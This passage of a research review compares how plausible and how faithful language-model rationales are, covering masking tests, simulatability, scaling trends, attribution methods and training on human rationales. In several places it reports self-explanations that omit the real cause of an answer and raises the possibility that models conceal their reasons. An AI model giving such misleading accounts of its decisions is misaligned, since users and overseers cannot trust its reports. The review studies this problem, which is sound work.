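The two studies reach opposite conclusions about faithfulness. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the words a model listed and checked whether its prediction changed. For the fine-tuned Mistral on e-SNLI, masking the listed words changed 16% of predictions, masking random words changed 27%, and masking the words that gradients ranked highest changed 50%. The listed words may have had less effect than random words because some lists were too short or contained words absent from the text, which would have left fewer words to mask.

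Brandl and Eberle, by contrast, found that masking the words in self-explanations changed the model's output more at first than masking the words that attribution methods ranked highest. The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text. But the comparison favors the self-explanations. These don't rank their words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the words by testing which removals changed the model's output most. When they removed the same words in a random order, the effect was smaller.

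### Earlier evidence from written explanations

The idea that larger models give more convincing reasons predates the studies of highlighted words. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model could learn to explain its answers in free text from at most 48 examples. They fine-tuned versions of T5 and a related question-answering model with 200 million, 770 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they instead put as many examples as would fit in the prompt.

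Three people rated each explanation by whether it justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 100 points, "weak yes" as 67, "weak no" as 33 and "no" as 0. The ratings covered only examples the model had answered correctly.

| Task | 200 million | 770 million | 2.8 billion | GPT-3 | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 16.7 | 32.7 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Commonsense questions | 25.5 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
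| Picking the sentence that makes less sense | 13.8 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| Explaining why a post is offensive | 21.4 | 27.2 | 33.8 | 52.6 | 64.9 |

Average scores rose with size on every task, though the last step also changed the model and training method. But for entailment pairs in e-SNLI, the score rose from 15.6 to 27.3 between the two smallest models and then stopped rising, with GPT-3 at 27.1. People also received their lowest ratings for explaining entailment, which is hard to do when the two sentences are nearly the same.

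These ratings measure a different kind of plausibility from ERASER's metrics. A rater can accept an explanation that uses none of the words an annotator would have marked, and fluent writing may make the rater more likely to accept it. The raters' agreement with one another on GPT-3's answers to the commonsense questions was only 0.12 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

### Do larger models describe their own decisions better?

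If larger models only became better at sounding human, their self-explanations would become more plausible but not more faithful. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) looked for a trend in faithfulness across 75 models from 13 families. The open models ranged from 500 million to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a text, ran the model again, and checked whether its prediction changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the added word. In one e-SNLI pair, the hypothesis was that an older man is outdoors, and the premise described him sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model labeled the pair neutral with a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers added "greyish" to describe the building, the model switched to entailment with a probability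 of 93.8%, but its explanation did not mention the word that had changed its answer.

A model could pass a simple version of this test by repeating the whole text in every explanation. To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues compare how often explanations mention added words that changed the prediction and how often they mention added words that did not. They ask for explanations of several lengths, plot the two rates against each other, and take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means mentions carry no information about which added words changed the prediction, and 1 means they identify these words perfectly.

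Larger models scored higher than smaller ones within each family, and scores also rose with accuracy. Siegel and colleagues warn that this may not extend to cases where a model conceals its actual reasons. Their tasks involved common sense, where the best way to reach the answer is usually the one that people find most convincing. A capable model that gave human-sounding reasons would therefore often describe its own reasoning correctly.

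A later study, in which Siegel also took part, found that the trend did not continue indefinitely. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might, for instance, judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

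normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from datasets about health, income, employment and marketing, and averaged the results of five observer models. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This gain was 35.6% of the largest possible gain (10.3 of 28.8 points, with all figures rounded).

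| Family | Gain, from the smallest or cheapest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Qwen 3 improved with each increase in size. But the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored best of all 18 models, and the companies' most capable models were generally no better than their cheaper ones. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the relationship with size no longer holds past a modest capability threshold. The models had not reached the limit of the measure. Perfect prediction was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model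 could have scored up to 77.8%.

Both studies found that very small models explain themselves badly and that larger ones do better. Their results differ as models grow further, perhaps because they test different things. Mentioning one added word is a narrower task than conveying a rule that an observer can apply to a new patient. Neither study compares explanations with human highlights, so a higher score on either test would not show that larger models point to more human-like evidence.

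Mayne and colleagues also checked whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observer. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But the advantage is small. For Qwen 3, the gain was 34.2% with self-explanations and 31.2% with the substitutes, so most of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself.

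### Do existing tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues describe self-explanations as highly plausible but "questionably faithful" in their July 2026 position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer. The small advantage of self-explanations over substitutes is some evidence against a strict version of this view.

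Their objections to the tests apply even if models have some self-knowledge. Tests that alter the input make sense only if the output responds mainly to the evidence. A language model may also react to spacing, capital letters or a missing comma, and may give different answers to an identical prompt. It can ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. Fayyaz and colleagues found an extreme case in which, before fine-tuning, masking every word of the e-SNLI pairs changed none of Mistral's or Llama 2's predictions. The models nearly always gave the same answer, so no rationale could have passed the test.

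The September 2026 study of edits avoids some of these problems. The researchers switched off random sampling, and the edited reviews are ordinary prose instead of fragments. But each model judged its own edits, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that text written by a model may contain patterns that the same model responds to, for example by favoring its own writing. Having the models also classify edits by other models or by people would show whether this affected the flip rate.

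Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to the usual measures of plausibility. Like Wiegreffe and Marasović, they want evaluations to allow for several valid explanations where people may reasonably differ, which edit precision does not do. They recommend asking experts to judge explanations in their own field and testing whether explanations help people make better decisions, though they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

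### Familiar test data and older models

ERASER's test sets were public long before Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were trained, so the training data of some of these models may include the labels and human rationales. Brandl and Eberle consider it likely that their models' training data included the film-review sentences, and cannot rule out that it included the human rationales too. If larger models memorize more of their training data, such overlap could produce part of the link between size and agreement. Agreement was lower on the forced-labor articles, which are less likely to have been in the training data, but those articles are also longer and harder. Repeating the size comparison on new texts with new human rationales would be a better check.

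The models are also far from the current frontier. The study of edits used models released in 2024, with at most 72 billion parameters. Brandl and Eberle tested no model above 12 billion, and the strongest model in Fayyaz and colleagues' comparison dates from April 2024. Mayne and colleagues included much more capable models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but did not compare the models' explanations with human highlights.

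## Why might a more accurate model not agree more with people?

Larger encoders usually classified texts better than smaller ones, but they did not highlight more of the evidence that people had marked. Larger generative models, however, made more of their edits on that evidence. The encoder results have four possible explanations. Attribution methods may misidentify what larger models rely on, or larger models may rely on evidence that people did not mark. The scoring may also hide real differences, or agreement may depend more on a model's training than on its size.

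### Attribution methods may misread larger models

A larger encoder may rely on more human-like evidence, but attention or gradients may not show this accurately. If so, the effect of size should depend on the attribution method, and sometimes it does. When Jakobsen and colleagues tested 16 encoders on CoS-E, agreement with people fell with size under attention rollout but rose under layer-wise relevance propagation.

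*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) explains that rollout assumes tokens mix in proportion to the attention weights at every layer. This assumption may distort rollout's rankings, because what attention passes on depends on both the weight and the vector it multiplies, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out. If one token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 10, the second contributes more (2 against 0.8), but rollout ranks it lower. Large encoders usually have more layers, so such errors may build up more in them, but neither paper tests this inference.

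Attribution methods can also favor certain words or positions that are not evidence for the label. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels. No word or position could be evidence, but the methods still consistently favored some over others. With ModernBERT, plain gradients favored the start of the text, while integrated gradients favored periods over commas. ModernBERT was not consistently less biased than BERT. The two models are close in size, so the experiment does not show that bias grows with size.

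Methods designed for encoders may also work badly on generative models. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, tested an alternative that repeatedly replaces 30% of a text's tokens with words suggested by RoBERTa and tracks how the probability of the model's next word changes. This method was more faithful than seven common ones on six models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. But they did not measure agreement with people. Their faithfulness test also altered the input and tracked probabilities, so it may favor a method that works the same way.

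LIME can test this explanation because it does not depend on a model's layers. If larger models generally agreed better with people but attention and gradients failed to show it, LIME should show the gain, but its results for smaller and larger encoders were nearly even. Misreading could still explain some of the sharp drops with other methods.

### Larger models also seemed less human-like in reading research

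Researchers who study reading ran into a similar puzzle. They use language models to predict how long people spend on each word, based on its surprisal:

surprisal = −log(probability of the word, given the words before it)

An unexpected word has high surprisal, and people tend to read it more slowly. In early studies, surprisal from better language models fitted reading times more closely, according to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026). The trend reversed with larger Transformers, and *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) examines why.

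Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, noticed that these studies had used only a model's final layer. They took the representation at each internal layer and converted it directly into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. They did this for 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and measured how much each layer's surprisal improved a prediction of human reading based on word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words. These are averages over the models, where a higher number means a better fit:

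| Human measure | Early layers (20–40% of the way through) | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze time, newspaper text | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, stories | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| Self-paced reading, single sentences | 23.4 | 1.8 |
| Time to choose the next word, stories | 4.3 | 31.8 |

When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. The exceptions were the word-choice task on stories and reading times in several languages other than English. Picking the best layer favors large models, because the number of layers ranged from 6 to 64 and more layers give more chances of a good score. But this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole result, because on the datasets where the trend changed most, typically about 80% of a large model's internal layers beat the best final-layer score in its family.

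Some encoder studies could have made a similar mistake. Wang, Shen and colleagues, for instance, took RoBERTa's attention scores from the last layer. However, Jakobsen and colleagues used rollout, which combines all the layers, and still found lower agreement in larger models. The parallel is also imperfect because a rationale from an early layer might look more human without showing what determined the final answer, making it more plausible but less faithful.

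The poor fit of the final layers was not simply a measurement error. A model can become less human-like because it gets better at its task. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes one explanation for the poor fit, which is that larger models predict rare words better than people do. Kuribayashi and colleagues' results support this, since using internal layers helped most with rare and long words.

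### Models may rely on evidence that people did not mark

In text classification, a more accurate encoder may use valid evidence that an annotator skipped. It may also use shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but are not real evidence. In either case, a rationale that accurately shows what the model relied on would agree less with human highlights. If this explanation is right, text that annotators left unmarked should help models reach correct answers.

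Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested how much classifiers need the text that people did not mark as evidence. They gave classifiers only the human-marked words and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. This is ERASER's sufficiency applied to human rationales, which they renamed "contextual impact" because a large fall suggests that the surrounding text mattered. The probability fell on average for BERT but tended to rise for ModernBERT, so the unmarked text seemed to make ModernBERT less confident in the correct label. Two encoders of similar size can therefore differ in how much they need unmarked text.

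Kamp and colleagues mostly found more correct predictions among the 10% of texts with the highest contextual impact than among the 10% with the lowest. They had expected models to do best where contextual impact was low. The result seems to support the idea that models are often right because of unmarked evidence, but arithmetic explains part of the pattern. The probability of the correct label can fall by 0.8 only if it starts at 0.8 or more, which means the model was already right.

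Even if good evidence often lies outside human rationales, Lu and Ma (2024) conclude in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* that an attribution method can do well on both properties. They compared six methods on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. The tasks were judging film-review sentences, identifying what a user wants from a voice assistant, and sorting newsgroup posts by topic. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of words, and LIME were the most faithful methods. On the first two tasks, these two methods also shared over 60% of their four most important words with the reference rankings.

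This evidence is weaker than it appears. GPT-4 wrote the reference rankings, which were checked against only one person, an NLP researcher (the rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.86). The texts in the first two tasks averaged only seven to nine words, so two random sets of four words from the same text would share about half their words. Over the full rankings, the attribution methods agreed only weakly with GPT-4.

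In the study's newsgroup posts, removing the words GPT-4 chose lowered BERT's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.22 for words chosen by integrated gradients and 0.89 for those chosen by Shapley values. Words that seem important to a reader can therefore also matter a great deal to a classifier. Both classifiers in the study were base-sized, so it cannot show whether the words important to readers and those important to classifiers differ more often in larger models.

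### The scoring may hide differences

Larger encoders may find better evidence that the scores don't reflect. If so, better annotations or a different metric should show a gain.

One problem is a fixed rationale length. Jakobsen and colleagues highlighted about 30% of every text, which is six words in a 20-word sentence. The highest possible token F1 for that sentence is 0.50 if a person marked two words and 0.67 if they marked 12. These limits apply to small and large models alike, but they reduce how much a better model can outscore a worse one.

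The problem persists in recent work. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) aims to make hate-speech classifiers agree equally well with different demographic groups. It highlights every token whose score is at or above the text's median, which is at least half of each post. In HateXplain, people marked about 3.4 of the 24 words in an average hateful post, so even a perfect ranking would get a token F1 of only about 0.44 under this rule.

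AUPRC avoids the problem because it needs no cutoff. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco trained classifiers toward human rationales and reported the gains in AUPRC both in points and as percentages. Dividing the gain in points by the percentage gain gives the approximate score before that training. On a dataset of tweets, the scores with LIME were 0.63 for BERT-Mini, 0.67 for DistilBERT and 0.65 for BERT-Large. With SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, they were 0.63, 0.63 and 0.64. BERT-Large has about 30 times as many parameters as BERT-Mini but shows no clear gain, even without a cutoff.

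Incomplete marking can also shrink a real difference between models. Suppose a review contains 40 tokens of evidence, but an annotator marked only a random 20. Two models each highlight 20 tokens. All of the larger model's highlights are real evidence, compared with 16 of the smaller model's. On average, 10 and 8 of them will match the annotator's marks, for token F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.40. The larger model still scores higher, but by less than it would if all the evidence were marked. The smaller model would score higher only if the larger one favored the kinds of evidence that annotators tend to skip.

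Kamp and colleagues found signs that strict marking leaves out useful words. On HateXplain, they compared rationales containing every word that any annotator marked with those containing only the words that all annotators marked. All four models kept more of their confidence with the broader rationales, though this is partly expected, since a longer rationale usually preserves more of the prediction.

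Disagreement between annotators limits how high any model can score, but the encoders often scored far below that limit. In Jakobsen and colleagues' study, agreement among people was about twice as high as agreement between people and models when the models' rationales came from relevance propagation. Larger models therefore had plenty of room to improve, and the scoring is unlikely to hide a large gain, though it could hide a modest one.

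### Training may matter more than size

Training a classifier only on labels does not reward it for using the same evidence as people. If this is why agreement does not increase, training a model with human rationales should increase agreement without making the model larger.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) tested this in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, using the film reviews that ERASER later adopted. They compared two nearly identical convolutional networks, which detect short patterns of words and here also gave each sentence a weight. The first network learned the weights from labels alone, while the second also learned which sentences contained human rationales. The second was slightly more accurate (90.0% against 88.5%), although these figures come from the best of several training runs.

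The researchers then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the three sentences that each network weighted most highly, for 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. For 43% of the reviews, the workers preferred the sentences from the network trained on rationales. They preferred those from the other network for 20% and called the rest equal. Attention learned from labels alone was still useful, since workers preferred the sentences it weighted most highly to random ones for 57% of the reviews and the random ones for only 16%.

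This is good evidence that training can make highlights more convincing, but not that it makes them more faithful. Strout and colleagues noticed that when both networks misclassified a review, the one trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while the other highlighted more sentences supporting the right label. There were too few such reviews for a firm conclusion.

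Resck and colleagues applied the idea to encoders of different sizes. In addition to the usual training on labels, they trained a classifier to score the correct class higher when given the human-marked words than when given random words from the same text. They varied the weight of this second goal to produce a range of classifiers, then chose one that balanced accuracy and agreement. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with LIME as the attribution method.

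| Dataset | Model | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | +2.46 | −0.84 |
| | DistilBERT | +1.11 | −0.80 |
| | BERT-Large | +2.51 | −0.73 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.64 | +0.37 |
| | DistilBERT | +1.32 | +0.09 |
| | BERT-Large | +0.94 | −0.15 |
| Movie Reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.39 | +0.28 |
| | DistilBERT | +0.50 | −0.28 |

Agreement improved in every case, while accuracy fell by less than one point. But the gains are small and may be overstated, because the researchers used test results to choose the classifiers. On the film reviews, AUPRC started at about 0.11 and stayed close to chance, which is about 0.08 because people had marked about 8% of the text. The size of the gain also depended on the attribution method. For BERT-Large on HateXplain, it was 8.79 points with SHAP and 2.51 with LIME.

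The gains may be small partly because Resck and colleagues trained only the final classification layer. The rest of each encoder stayed fixed, so training on the rationales could not change how it represented the text. When DeYoung and colleagues trained their whole hard-selection model on human rationales, agreement rose much more on some datasets.

However, training models to match human rationales does not reliably make them more accurate. Kamp and colleagues trained four models with 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six tasks, adding a penalty when the models' attention differed from human highlights. Average performance improved on six versions for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. Only 10 of these 27 improvements were consistent across training runs, and five of those were for BERT. A model can often do about as well without the penalty,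 which helps explain why a more accurate model does not necessarily agree more with people.

Training with rationales helped most clearly on unfamiliar topics. When BERT had to decide whether a sentence contained an argument, this training raised its F1 by 14% on new topics but only 1% on topics it had already seen. The other three models showed no benefit on new topics. Resck and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Their chosen DistilBERT classifier lost 0.8 points of accuracy on HateXplain but gained 0.47 on a different collection of hateful tweets. Both results suggest that models trained on labels alone had learned some shortcuts, which supports the idea that models can be right using evidence people would not mark.

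### Which explanations fit both encoders and generative models?

None of these studies tested why the two kinds of model gave different results, so what follows is inference.

The training explanation fits both sets of results most directly. Fine-tuning on labels does not push a large encoder towards human-like evidence any more than a small one. Generative models, however, learn from text in which people explain their judgments, and larger models may learn more from it. Their self-explanations could then become more human-like with size, whether or not their predictions rely on the words they cite. On this account, size helps when the training data includes information about human evidence. Narang and colleagues' T5 models, which learned from human rationales, offer mixed support. The larger model agreed better with people on MultiRC but slightly worse on film reviews.

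Both results could also occur if attribution methods misidentify the evidence a model uses. Self-explanations do not depend on attention or gradients, so if larger models rely on more human-like evidence, their own edits might show it where attribution had failed. The roughly even LIME results for encoders are evidence against this explanation, though LIME may have problems of its own.

Unmarked evidence explains the encoder results well, but it explains the generative ones only if large models use many unmarked cues and still name the words that a person would name. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) provides some evidence against this as a complete explanation, because it found that the faithfulness of self-explanations generally rose with size too, although the results depended heavily on the model and task. Part of that rise may again come from the smallest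 models' trouble following instructions, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*.

In the generative study, agreement seems to rise too quickly with size to have been missed in the narrower range of models that Heyen and colleagues tested. The scoring explanation would work if the rise were slow enough to be visible only across the much wider range of generative models, but edit precision rose by 3.2 points with each doubling in size. At that rate, Heyen and colleagues should have found a gain of about 12 points across their 14-fold range of DeBERTaV3 models, whereas their results are consistent with a gain of only two or three. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures of agreement.

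An experiment could separate these explanations by training several sizes of one generative model, first on labels alone and then on labels with human rationales. Researchers would compare each model's attribution scores and self-explanations with human annotations that mark all the evidence in new texts. If only the self-explanations agreed better with the annotations as model size increased, the likely cause would be how the rationales were obtained. If the attribution scores also agreed better, but only after training on rationales, the result would support the training explanation.
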